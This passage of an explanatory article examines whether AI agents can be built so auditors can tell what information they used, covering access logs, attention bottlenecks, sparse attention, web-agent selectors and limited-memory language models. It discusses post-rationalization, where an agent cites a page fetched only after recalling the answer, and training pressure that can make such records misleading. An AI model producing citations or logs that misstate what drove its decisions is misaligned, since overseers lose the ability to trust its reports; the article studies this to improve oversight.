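# Can AI agents be built so that what they look at can be audited?

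## What it means to audit an agent's access to information

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task over several steps and chooses each next step itself. Most agents today combine a large language model, a program that produces text, with ordinary software that lets the model search the web, read files, run code or send messages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), agents pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". An audit is a formal review, by insiders or an independent outsider, of whether a system meets the standards that apply to it. Since nobody watches most of an agent's steps as they happen, an auditor usually has to review them afterwards, using whatever the system stored.

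An auditor wants to know, among other things, what information an agent had when it made a decision and whether that information affected the decision. Some designers try to build agents so that these questions can be answered. They let information reach the agent only through an access channel, such as a search tool or a database query, and for each use they keep an access record of what the agent requested, what came back, and when.

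### A question about two drugs

Suppose a pharmacist asks an agent whether a patient on simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, can also take the antibiotic clarithromycin. The enzyme CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin, and *Personalized statin therapy*, a review of statins, lists clarithromycin among the potent inhibitors of that enzyme. Taking the two drugs together raises the body's exposure to simvastatin about tenfold, according to studies that *A population-based analysis of the risk of drug interaction* cites. Reports of rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, are about six times as frequent as usual when patients combine simvastatin with drugs that inhibit CYP3A4.

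The agent answers correctly. It warns against the combination, gives the tenfold figure and links to a page on drug interactions. It may have searched, read the page and written down what it found. It may have recalled both the fact and the link without looking anything up, where "recalled" means only that the trained model produced them unaided. Or it may have recalled the fact and then fetched a supporting page so that it could cite one. The pharmacist sees the same text in all three cases. The difference does no harm today, but it will matter when the medical advice changes, because an agent that works from the page will follow the new advice and one that works from recall may not.

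### The routes by which information arrives

The model's current input, called the prompt, contains the pharmacist's question, the developer's standing instructions, any attached documents and anything earlier steps have added. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles this text and so has a copy of it, but the developer decides whether the harness keeps that copy.

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to any input. Researchers call the facts stored in them parametric knowledge. Using this knowledge leaves no record because the model runs the same kind of arithmetic for every word, with no separate event when it draws on a particular fact. A log can record the exact version of the weights, which determines what facts are stored, but not which of them the model used.

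Finding out what a model takes from its weights therefore requires experiments. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran several for *ColdDDI*, a benchmark for predicting drug interactions. They replaced drug names with placeholders, swapped in synonyms, and checked whether models did better on drugs approved long ago, which they did not. Open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with no extra training for the task, scored close to chance on the hardest pairs. These results may well not hold for a larger model given a pair as well known as simvastatin and clarithromycin.

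A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and the harness carries out; the result is added to the model's input as new text. Using a tool to fetch passages from a search engine or database is called retrieval, and the list of queries and returned passages is the retrieval trace. Tool calls are the easiest route to log, because a call has no effect until the harness acts on it, but the log can still be incomplete. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harness can record that a database call took place but drop both the query and the data that came back.

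Stored memory consists of notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions and the harness later loads into the input. A log may show that a note was loaded but not how the agent came to write it. If the agent misread a file three months ago and therefore wrote "tolerates this combination", today's log contains the note but not the misreading.

Agents vary widely in how much of their activity they show users by default. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents, using public information available at the end of 2025. Ten provided detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning, and six showed a summary of the reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice once the user hit a limit. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so some may keep logs that no public page mentions.

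In the pharmacist's case, a good log of tool calls would show an auditor if the agent had recalled the fact and looked nothing up, because there would be no search between the question and the answer. If the agent read the page and wrote from it, the log would contain a query, a page and an answer. If it recalled the fact and fetched the page only to have a citation, the log would contain the same three things, possibly in the same order and with the same timings. Much of the difficulty in auditing an agent's access to information is in telling these last two cases apart.

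### Four conditions

An agent's access to information is auditable when the record includes all the information that went into a decision (completeness), shows what drove the decision (use), and matches what happened (integrity), and when a person can read it (readability). Each of these four conditions can fail while the others hold. The scheme of Nian and colleagues also covers compliance with policy and responsibility for actions.

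A log can be incomplete even when every entry in it is accurate. For example, the agent may read the interaction page through a logged search while the harness also loads a memory note about the patient that no log covers. The page did shape the answer, and its entry is accurate and open to anyone, but the auditor has no idea that the note existed. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), from Office 365 for IT Pros, describes a real gap of this kind, since closed, in which Microsoft's office assistant could use a file that its audit record did not name. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) classed this as an incident, although nobody had reported direct harm.

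Strict completeness is hardly attainable for an agent built on a language model, because no log records when the agent draws on knowledge in the model's weights. Designers can try to reduce what the weights hold, so that the agent has to look facts up, or they can settle for a narrower condition that covers only information arriving while the agent runs. The narrower condition is still useful because it lets an auditor infer that the agent lacked a piece of information when no log contains it. For example, a particular patient's kidney results are presumably not in the weights, so if every run-time route is logged and no log contains the results, the agent did not have them.

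Use fails when the agent recalls the interaction and then fetches a page to cite. The log records all run-time access accurately and legibly, but the page it points to contributed nothing to the decision. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A record is faithful if it shows what influenced the decision, rather than merely looking plausible.

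The drug benchmark measures whether the evidence given to a system affects its predictions. Liang and colleagues took 1,900 approved drugs and 565,731 recorded interactions between them. For each pair, they marked whether a biomedical database held a shared enzyme, transporter or target that could plausibly explain the interaction (for simvastatin and clarithromycin, CYP3A4 is the obvious candidate). They then masked or disrupted the shared item and checked whether the predictions changed. The predictions changed strongly for a language model with extra training on the task and for EmerGNN, a conventional system that uses only the database. Two other systems, TIGER and MKG-FENN, hardly reacted, although both had the same kind of evidence available, and a log of inputs would not have shown this difference.

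A one-billion-parameter language model with that extra training also found 89 to 93 percent of the interactions where a shared item existed, compared with 40 to 62 percent where none did. This gap is consistent with the model relying on the evidence, though pairs without a shared item may also be harder for other reasons. None of these systems is an agent that gathers its own evidence, but the distinction between having evidence and using it applies to agents too.

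Integrity, the condition security engineers know best, requires that the log be accurate and that nobody can alter it unnoticed. If the log sits in an ordinary database table, someone could respond to a complaint by changing "tenfold" to "twofold" in the stored copy of a page. Every access would still have its entry, and the entry would still name the page that drove the answer, but the log would misstate what the agent read. Engineers can make such changes detectable by chaining the entries, so that each carries a fingerprint computed from the one before and a later edit breaks the chain. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of such tamper-evident records. Integrity also depends on who writes the log. A harness that records each call as it executes it is a more reliable source than an agent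 that summarises its own searches at the end.

A system can meet every other requirement and still produce a log that people can't read. Many retrieval systems convert texts into long lists of numbers to compare them, and a design could pass the interaction page to the model in that form and log exactly those numbers. The log would be complete and accurate, and the model would have based its answer on those numbers, but no pharmacist could understand them. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a mild case in Microsoft's compliance records, which stored part of each interaction in Base64, an encoding that looks like gibberish but that a technician can easily decode. Length is probably a more common obstacle to reading logs.

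An engineer can check completeness and integrity largely by inspecting the harness and the storage, and readability by giving the log to someone to read. Reading the log can't establish use, because use depends on what would have happened if the page's contents had been different.

### What the agent read and what it concluded

A log can meet all four conditions and still not record the agent's reasoning. The sentence that gives the tenfold figure for simvastatin also gives a figure of about fourfold for atorvastatin, a related drug. An agent could read that sentence, use the wrong number and tell the pharmacist that simvastatin exposure rises fourfold. A flawless access log would let the auditor see that the answer disagrees with the page, but not how the agent made the mistake.

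Many models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and the slip might be visible there. But the model generates this text the same way it generates the answer, whereas the harness logs calls independently of the model. Experiments are needed to test whether the written reasoning matches the computation behind the answer.

Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between evidence that supports a conclusion and events that influence it. A false memory note can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. In the pharmacist's case, when the agent cites a page it fetched after it had its answer, the page supports the answer but did not influence it. Reviewers who check only whether a source supports a statement will pass that answer.

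Training can widen the gap between the record of what an agent looked at and what its answer relied on. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores outputs, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This creates optimization pressure, a push towards whatever raises the score, whether or not anyone intended it. If the score checks only that the drug answer is correct, the model scores the same whether it reads the page or recalls the fact. If the score also includes a bonus for a fitting citation, fetching a page afterwards scores as well as reading it first. Neither score favours an honest record, so the habit the model learns may depend on which is easier to learn.

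### What the common designs record

The designs differ mainly in where they place the channel. In a selected-input design, a part of the model called the selector sees the whole input and picks a few pieces, and another part, the reader, decides from those pieces. Researchers call this an attention bottleneck. With hard attention, the reader receives only the selected pieces. Soft attention gives it a weighted mix of the whole input, which is much harder to audit. The table assumes hard attention and a harness that stores calls in full.

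| Design | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Selected input | The pieces that reached the reader | What the selector saw in the rest and how that shaped its choice |
| Database lookup | The query and the entry that came back | Facts already in the weights; whether the entry changed the answer |
| Logged tool call | The request, its arguments, the result and the time | Recall from the weights; anything that bypasses the harness; influence on the answer |
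| Citation | A source for a given statement | Whether the source produced the statement; pages read and not cited |
| Chain of thought | The text the model wrote before answering or acting | Any computation that never became text |

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Claims about these designs rest on very different kinds of evidence. A working system shows that the design can be built and how much accuracy or speed it loses, but it doesn't show whether the record is faithful. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried. For example, one can prove that if a reader receives three passages, a fourth can affect it only through the choice of those three. The difficulty is usually whether the assumptions hold, and this proof assumes that the fourth passage has no other connection to the reader.

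In training experiments, researchers put a model under a known optimization pressure and examine the results. These experiments can show that a given pressure is able to distort a record, but not how often that happens in commercial products, whose training few outsiders have seen.

An intervention test changes one recorded item, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the output changes as it should. For the pharmacist's question, a tester would edit the page to read "twofold" and run the agent again. The tester also needs a run without the edit for comparison. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) stress this need for citations in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. A changed answer is easier to interpret than an unchanged one. If the answer changes to twofold, the page was the cause. If it stays at tenfold, the agent may have ignored the page, but it may also have found the figure on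 a second page, or read the edited page and discounted it as implausible, as a careful reader arguably would.

Capability measurements test what an agent can do without the channel. For example, an auditor could switch off search and ask the agent about the two drugs again. If the agent now fails repeatedly, it was probably not relying on recall before. If it succeeds, it could have been relying on recall, but the auditor cannot tell from this test whether it did so on the occasion under audit.

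Field observation means studying agents in ordinary use, through their logs or their public documentation. It can reveal ways information reaches an agent that no laboratory set-up included, such as a memory note loaded by an add-on that the designers never considered. But the observer can't control the conditions, and seldom has an independent record of events to check the log against.

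## Agents that see only selected parts of their input

Researchers first built selected-input agents to play video games. A game frame holds tens of thousands of pixels, and most of them don't matter for the next move. If an agent acts on only a few regions, a person can see what it looks at by highlighting those regions on the screen. Two teams at Google companies published influential versions in 2019 and 2020 and presented them as interpretable. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still give interpretability as the main advantage of attention-based agents.

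### Soft attention in Atari games

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, trained an agent with soft attention on 57 Atari games. At each step a vision network turns the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell holds two lists of numbers, a key that is matched against queries and a value that holds the content the agent gets back. Both include a fixed code for the cell's position.

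The agent has a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. The network produces four queries from that memory alone, before it receives anything from the new frame. For each query, the agent compares the query with all 540 keys and uses a softmax function to turn the results into positive weights that sum to one. It then multiplies each cell's value by its weight and adds up the results. The recurrent network receives the four sums, the queries, and the previous action and reward, and picks the next move.

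Because keys and values contain both content and position, the agent can match on content and read off the position, for example to find where the ghosts are, or match on position and read off the content, for example to find what is directly ahead. In the racing game Enduro, the agent used one query to search the horizon for cars and then track them by their appearance, and another mostly to monitor a zone in front of the player's car.

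The bottleneck did not hurt the agent's overall play. On a scale where 100 percent is a human player's score, its median over the games was 407 percent, against 285 percent for a strong network without attention. When Mott and colleagues replaced the agent's queries with fixed ones, its median over seven games fell from 541 to 275 percent.

They also checked whether the highlighted regions influenced the moves. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they pasted an extra enemy fish into the picture at a place and time that never occurred in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish existed only in the picture, so the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again. In a second test, they blurred small spots of the frame and measured how much the agent's choice of action changed. The sensitive spots matched the attention maps well.

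The softmax used in soft attention never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every cell contributes something to every answer, and a record of the weights can't prove that the agent lacked any part of the picture. In a third test, Mott and colleagues set all weights below a tenth of the largest one to zero, and the agent still scored about as well on four games. Its general level of play therefore did not depend on the smallest weights, although a particular move might have.

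The cells are also hard to audit because each one summarises a neighbourhood of pixels, and the vision network has its own memory, through which information can spread to adjacent cells at each step. After a few dozen steps, a highlighted cell could contain information from the far side of the screen. Mott and colleagues warn that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

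### Ten patches out of 529

*Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) uses hard attention instead. The agent shrinks each frame to 96 by 96 pixels and slides a 7-by-7-pixel window across it in steps of four pixels. The window fits in 23 positions along each side, which gives 529 overlapping patches. With three colour values per pixel, each patch contains 147 numbers.

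The selector uses two small sets of learned weights to turn each patch into a key and a query of four numbers each. It multiplies every key with every query, divides the results by the square root of 147 and applies softmax to each row to produce a 529-by-529 attention matrix. Tang and colleagues describe this matrix as a vote. Row *i*, which sums to one, shows how patch *i* divides a single vote among all the patches, and the sum of column *j* is the total that patch *j* receives. The agent keeps the ten patches with the highest totals and drops the other 519.

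The reader, which Tang and colleagues call the controller, is a recurrent network with 16 neurons. For each frame, it receives twenty numbers, the two coordinates of the centre of each of the ten patches.

The agent has 3,667 learned parameters, 1,184 in the selector and 2,483 in the controller. A rival agent built on a "world model", a network that learns to compress and predict frames, has 4.7 million. The usual training method, which calculates small adjustments to the parameters, works poorly with abrupt operations such as sorting patches and keeping only the top ten. Tang and colleagues therefore used an evolution strategy, which has 256 variants of the parameters play the game and generates the next batch around those that scored best.

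The agent averaged 914 points over 100 runs of CarRacing, where it must drive round a random track and 900 counts as solved. In DoomTakeCover, where it must dodge fireballs for as long as possible and 750 counts as solved, it averaged 1,125. The world-model agent's published scores were 906 and 1,092. The gap in the Doom task means little because scores vary so much between runs (the standard deviation was 589).

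The differences were much larger when Tang and colleagues altered the scenes without retraining the agents. The table gives average scores. The rivals' scores on unaltered scenes come from Tang and colleagues' own reproductions. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method, and the genetic algorithm evolved all parts of a world-model network together.

| Scene | Patch agent | World model | Genetic algorithm | PPO |
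|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, unaltered | 914 | 901 | 859 | 865 |
| Colours shifted | 866 | 655 | 442 | 505 |
| Black bars at the sides | 900 | 166 | 675 | 615 |
| Red blob beside the track | 898 | 446 | 833 | 855 |
| DoomTakeCover, unaltered | 1,125 | 959 | – | – |
| Higher walls | 934 | 243 | – | – |
| Different floor | 1,120 | 218 | – | – |
| Hovering text | 1,035 | 240 | – | – |

These results fit the idea that the agent ignores scenery. However, Tang and colleagues concede that they chose changes that suit attention-based methods, and none of these changes affected the objects that matter for the task. The agent failed under other changes. When they added a second lane beside the track, the car crossed over and drove on that lane instead. The agent also failed when they replaced the grass with online videos, and it scored −58 with random noise in the background.

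### What a highlighted patch means

The controller receives only the positions of the ten patches, as twenty numbers, while a person who sees the patches drawn on the screen also sees the picture inside each one. To that person the patches look easy to interpret, because they sit on the edges of the road, shift to a bend before the car turns, and cover the fireballs in Doom. But if a tester repainted the inside of a patch and the ranking stayed the same, the controller would receive the same numbers and the steering could not change. The selector is the part that responds to appearance, and it ranks patches with red and white corner markings or fire at the top and featureless ones at the bottom.

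The ranking also depends on patches that nobody sees highlighted. Take a toy version with three patches, A, B and C, in which the agent keeps only one:

| | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| From B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| From C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The agent keeps A. Suppose something changes in patch C, so that it gives 0.2 to A, 0.6 to B and 0.2 to itself, while the other votes stay the same. The totals become 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and the agent keeps B. Patch C has changed what the controller receives without appearing in the record. In the real agent, all 529 patches influence the selection in this way, so the choice of patches can carry information about the parts of the image that the agent dropped.

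One of the failure experiments suggests that this happens in practice. Tang and colleagues trained new agents from scratch with random noise in place of the grass. The agents selected only patches of noise, never the road, yet one with ten patches averaged 577 points and one with twenty averaged 660. Tang and colleagues call this a noise-avoiding policy. The controller apparently identified the road as the area without patches. An auditor who assumed that the agent relied only on the highlighted patches would conclude that the road had played no part in its driving.

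The Doom agent is a milder example. It often selects patches on the status panel at the bottom of the screen, especially the portrait in the middle, even though the panel doesn't show where the fireballs are. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses these fixed points as anchors for estimating its distance to the fireballs, but they report no test of this. The selector sends its patches in order of rank, so a panel patch near the top of the list could also indicate to the controller that few fireballs are in view. Under either explanation, a viewer would be wrong to assume that the agent is responding to what the portrait shows.

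As an access record, the list of coordinates does well on completeness because the controller receives nothing else from outside. Anyone who has the trained controller and the coordinates from every frame since the start of the run can recompute each move exactly. The earlier coordinates are needed because the controller has a memory. The list doesn't show why the selector chose those patches or which of the twenty numbers affected a move.

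### From patches to objects

Pinto and Tavares (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, replaced the square patches with regions of similar colour. Their agent reduces the frame to at most eight colours and treats each connected area of one colour as a candidate object. It describes each object with eleven numbers, such as its colour, size and position. A typical frame contains 11 to 13 candidates instead of 529. The selector picks a single object, and the controller receives only the coordinates of its centre.

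This agent has 1,406 parameters. In CarRacing it averaged 910 points, against 889 for a patch agent that Pinto and Tavares retrained with the same reduced budget. It trained in 36.5 hours instead of 97. In DoomTakeCover the two agents' scores did not differ significantly (931 and 959). A larger version that selects ten objects reached 1,193.

The controller can drive a car using the coordinates of one position, without information about what is there. Pinto and Tavares attribute this to an implicit "agreement" between the selector and the controller, which evolve together. If the selector always picks the same kind of thing, such as the smaller area of grass, the controller can act on the coordinates alone. The agreement does not appear in the record, so a person has to infer it by watching many frames.

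The one-object Doom agent also casts doubt on the earlier highlights. Its colour reduction removes the fireballs before the selector runs. The agent follows the rightmost monster and moves rhythmically from side to side, which works because the monsters aim at the player's current position. The patch agent does highlight fireballs but scores no better, so Pinto and Tavares suggest that its controller may also rely on regular movement and disregard the fireballs' coordinates. An intervention test could settle this by shifting only those coordinates and checking whether the agent moves differently.

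### Selection inside large language models

Developers have since applied hard selection to large language models, mainly because it saves computation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model that uses it throughout. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and ordinary attention mixes information from all the earlier tokens. In DeepSeek's version, a small component called the indexer first scores every earlier token. The model then applies ordinary attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 1.6 percent of a 128,000-token input.

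DeepSeek-AI found no substantial loss in performance on short or long inputs compared with the previous model, which did not use selection. The new model scored four points higher on one independent test with long documents. According to *LiteTopK* (2026), the method now underlies widely deployed models, including DeepSeek-V4. Hard selection at this scale therefore seems to reduce performance little or not at all.

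It is much less useful as an access record. *IndexCache* (2026), which proposes sharing selections between layers to save computation, explains that every layer of the model scores all the earlier tokens and selects its own subset. A full log would therefore need a separate list of up to 2,048 positions for each layer and each token. Even that log would not show what information the model lacked, because after the first layer, the numbers that represent a token already contain information from other tokens. A passage that one layer skips can still reach it through a token that it keeps. In the game agent, by contrast, a dropped patch can affect the controller only through the choice of patches. If the pharmacist's question and the interaction page together come to fewer than 2,048 tokens, the indexer drops nothing.

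The game agents' selectors evolved together with their controllers to raise the score. DeepSeek-AI instead trains the indexer to imitate the main model's attention and keeps this training signal separate from the main one. Optimization pressure from the task therefore reaches the indexer only through the attention it copies, which might help an auditor. The imitation is loose, however. *A Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges of Native Top-k Sparse Attention* (2025) found that only about 60 percent of the indexer's picks matched the tokens with the highest exact attention scores, although the model still did well on the benchmark.

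### Selection in models that read images

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can also discard parts of their input to reduce computation. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) lists several methods, including passing fewer image tokens to the language model and removing them after an early layer. With the latter method, the remaining tokens may already have absorbed information from the removed ones. The paper also points out that attention to the image can fall even though blocking it reduces accuracy by at least as much as before, so attention weights are a poor guide to what the model needs.

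A cleaner design selects parts of the input before the model sees any of it. In *GazeVLM* (2025), gaze determines which regions of a picture the model receives. Across three models, this made answers 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than shrinking the whole picture to the same amount of data. Choosing regions that stand out visually did worse than shrinking, so the gain depended on a selection method that suited the question.

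In *TAB*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built a soft bottleneck that a person can edit. Their model compares two images and describes what has changed. All visual information passes through a single attention map per image, and the total weight on the image can fall to zero, which ordinary softmax does not allow. When they set the map to zero, the model always reported that nothing had changed. When they corrected the map for wrong captions, the share of captions naming the right object rose from 88.9 to 91.5 percent. The same edits had no effect on the original model. With fine-grained patches, the bottleneck model's captions matched or beat the original's on three datasets, but with coarser patches they were worse on two of them.

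These edits show that the map influences the caption, but people could read the map only because the model was trained to make it readable. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues had rewarded the model for attending to boxes that human annotators drew around the changes. In one dataset, the map pointed to the changed object in 98 percent of image pairs that contained a change, compared with 32 percent when the model was trained without this reward, even though the captions were almost as good. Eleven layers of processing also mix the patches before they reach the bottleneck, so a highlighted patch may contain information from elsewhere in either image. The model is small and specialised, and Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues leave general-purpose models to future work.

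### Web agents with a separate selector

*FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest language-model counterpart to the game agents, a web agent built from two models. A small model takes the user's goal and a text version of the web page with numbered lines, and returns the ranges of lines it classifies as relevant. The software deletes the other lines, inserts a note of how many it removed, and gives the result to a larger model, which chooses the next click or keystroke. The larger model receives the selected lines word for word, so people can read the record of its input directly.

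The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on two sets of web tasks, with about half to two-thirds of each page removed. The ranges cover different models used to select which parts of the page to keep, and the standard errors are 2 to 3 percentage points.

| Acting model | Tasks | Full page | Selected lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | WorkArena | 53.6 | 51.5–53.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | WebArena | 36.5 | 32.3–39.6 |
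| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WorkArena | 56.7 | 52.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena | 44.6 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | WorkArena | 27.0 | 33.9–38.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | WebArena | 22.0 | 21.8–22.0 |

Scores thus fell by a few points at most with these selectors, and Qwen3 did better on WorkArena when it saw less. A weak selector lowers scores more. When an eight-billion-parameter model chose the lines, GPT-4.1's score on WorkArena fell to 43.9 percent. Most of Claude's failures occurred because the selector had returned too little. All the acting models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones, so it is uncertain how much selection would lower scores today.

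As with the game agents, the selector reads everything, so its choice can reflect lines it dropped. The acting model also keeps its past reasoning, so a line missing from the current page may still appear in what the model wrote two steps earlier. An auditor would need the selected lines and the model's reasoning from the whole session.

Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, looked for the parts of a page that an agent can't do without. They took successful runs, asked the agent which page elements were relevant to its action, removed those elements and let the agent continue. On WorkArena, removal led to failure in both of two attempts at only 81 of 321 sampled steps. An agent's own list of what was relevant is therefore weak evidence of what it needed. The lists weren't necessarily wrong in the other cases, since the agent may have found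 the same information elsewhere or recovered later. Where removal caused failure both times, the researchers narrowed the set down, usually to a single element.

They then used these essential elements to develop a pruning program, ordinary software that shortens pages by fixed rules. It kept about a fifth of each page and preserved 84 percent of the original success rate on WorkArena and 89 percent on a second benchmark, WebLinx. This loss is larger than Kerboua and colleagues reported for most of their pairings, but the program also cut more of each page. It took about a tenth of a second per page, whereas a large language model selecting content as FocusAgent does took over a minute. An auditor can also read the program's rules, run it again on a stored page and trace why it removed a particular line, which the learned selectors do not allow.

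## Models that look facts up instead of remembering them

No log records what a model recalls from its weights, so some designers try to keep facts out of the weights. A model that had never memorised the tenfold figure for simvastatin would have to look it up.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues trained small models on this principle in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025). They renamed the design "limited memory language model", or LMLM, in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2026).

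Earlier systems gave models outside information without removing any facts from the weights. kNN-LM (2020) searches stored training text at every token and blends what it finds into the prediction. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), also from 2020, puts retrieved documents into the prompt. RETRO (2022) feeds retrieved passages into the model's attention layers. All three make it easy to log what was retrieved, but the model still has all its memorised facts and can use them at any point.

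### How the training works

Zhao and colleagues store each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon", "Birth Date" and "August 15, 1769". To find such facts in about three billion tokens of Wikipedia text, they first had OpenAI's GPT-4o insert lookups into a small set of passages. Because GPT-4o had access to each whole passage, some of its lookups were for facts that nothing earlier in the text suggested. They used a second model to remove the 10% of lookups that were hardest to predict. They then trained a third model, the annotator, on the cleaned examples and used it to mark up the whole corpus. The annotator's lookups produced a database of 54.6 million facts.

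A language model trains by predicting each token from the tokens before it. The loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct token a lower probability, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. For an LMLM the loss is

L(θ) = − Σₜ mₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₍<t₎)

where xₜ is the token at position t, x₍<t₎ is everything before it and θ stands for the weights. The mask mₜ is 0 for the tokens of a returned value (and for the marker that closes the lookup) and 1 for everything else. A bad guess at a returned value therefore costs nothing, and training has no direct reason to store that value. The tokens of the request do count, so the model learns when to make a lookup and how to word it.

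Suppose the text so far is "Napoleon was born on". The model writes a marker that opens a lookup, then "Napoleon", then "Birth Date", then a marker that requests the value. The software pauses the model, turns the request into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and compares it with the vectors of the stored facts. If the best match has a similarity of at least 0.6, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the software inserts the stored value. Otherwise it inserts "unknown". In this example it inserts "August 15, 1769", and the model then writes the date into the sentence. In training, this second copy of the date does count towards the loss, but the model can predict it by copying the first.

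### What the first models could do

The largest model had 382 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues compared it with an ordinary model that had the same architecture and training text but no lookups, and with Llama 2 7B, a Meta model about 18 times the size. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. T-REx is the percentage of statements missing their final word that the model completes correctly within its next five words.

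| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| LMLM, 382M | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| LMLM, database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Ordinary twin, 382M | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0 | 60.5 |

On five tests of general language understanding, the LMLM averaged 37.8 and its twin 37.7, so the missing facts did not weaken the LMLM's other abilities.

The second row matters most for an auditor. Without the database, the model's biographies were slightly worse than the twin's, yet it still completed 38.5 percent of the T-REx statements. Some of these are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, so the figure overstates how much knowledge the weights store. But Zhao and colleagues concede that some knowledge remains, and the 2026 version's claim that such models "always rely on lookups" for facts is too strong. The tests also don't measure how often a model would look facts up unprompted, because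 the software raised the probability of the lookup markers in the biography test and forced a lookup at the missing word in T-REx.

Another gap is that a claim can appear next to a lookup without having come from it. In one sample biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the model looked up the year he joined his club and got back the club's name, "Kawasaki Frontale". It then wrote "2013", which no lookup had returned. It also wrote, without a lookup, that he played baseball as a boy. An auditor can catch both by comparing the log with the text, which an ordinary model doesn't allow.

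The results also cover a narrow range. The models are tiny by current standards and were trained only on Wikipedia, and the database holds only facts in the form of entity, relation and value. Even with the database, about two-thirds of the claims in the biographies were unsupported.

### Deleting facts to see what remains

If a fact exists only in the database, deleting its entry should make the model unable to state it. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested this on the 382-million-parameter model. They put each question to it under three conditions:

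- With the database intact, they measured how often the model normally answers correctly.
- With the fact deleted but lookups still working, they measured how often it recovers the answer from some other entry.
- With the fact deleted and lookups switched off, a correct answer has to come from the weights (or from luck).

Each deletion removed an entry and every other entry that stated the same fact under different names. Raeesi and Roed ran 12,228 deletion tests, asking about each of 2,038 target facts in six phrasings. They used the database that Zhao and colleagues had released and twelve small ones of their own, about countries, politicians and sports. Some of their databases contained decoys, such as an entry for the "Seat of Government" of the "Government of United States", which still led to Washington, D.C., after they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States.

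| Database | Correct when intact | Still correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Released LMLM database | about 46% | 0.7% |
| One plain entry per fact | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Added entries with similar wording but different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Added decoys that lead to the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11 percent of tests, or about 14 times. Nearly all the deleted answers it still gave with lookups on therefore came from similar entries.

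Results varied widely around the averages. In the countries database with decoys, between 23 and 46 percent of the deleted facts survived, depending on the phrasing. Almost none survived in the matching politicians database, but the model had failed on nearly every question before anything was deleted. Two of the sports databases had the same problem. The audit's software also returned the closest entry even when no entry reached the 0.6 threshold, which may have let more answers through than the original "unknown" rule would have.

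Different scoring helps explain the gap between the 0.11 percent figure and the T-REx result. T-REx accepts the right word anywhere in the first five words, while Raeesi and Roed required the whole answer to match. They also recorded what share of the correct answer's words appeared in the output. With lookups off, that share was below 10 percent in 75 of the 78 combinations of database and phrasing, but it reached 18 percent for one set of sentences about countries. So the weights probably hold somewhat more than the 0.11 percent figure suggests. A model that has learned to copy whatever a lookup returns may also do badly when the lookup returns nothing, even if its weights contain the fact.

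The audit's results are fairly encouraging about the completeness of a log, because when the model finds Washington through the decoy, both the lookup and the entry are recorded. But they also suggest that deleting an entry doesn't guarantee that the model can no longer obtain the fact. Raeesi and Roed hold whoever runs the database responsible for finding and deleting the paraphrases too.

### Requests that nobody can read

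In the original design, the model has to compress what it needs into an entity and a short relation, and a poorly worded request can miss the right entry. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the written request. When the model writes the marker that opens a lookup, the software uses the model's hidden state, the numbers in its last layer at that moment, as the search vector. Each database entry pairs a vector with a short piece of ordinary text and a pointer to the document it came from. The software inserts the text from the entry whose vector is closest, and the model continues writing.

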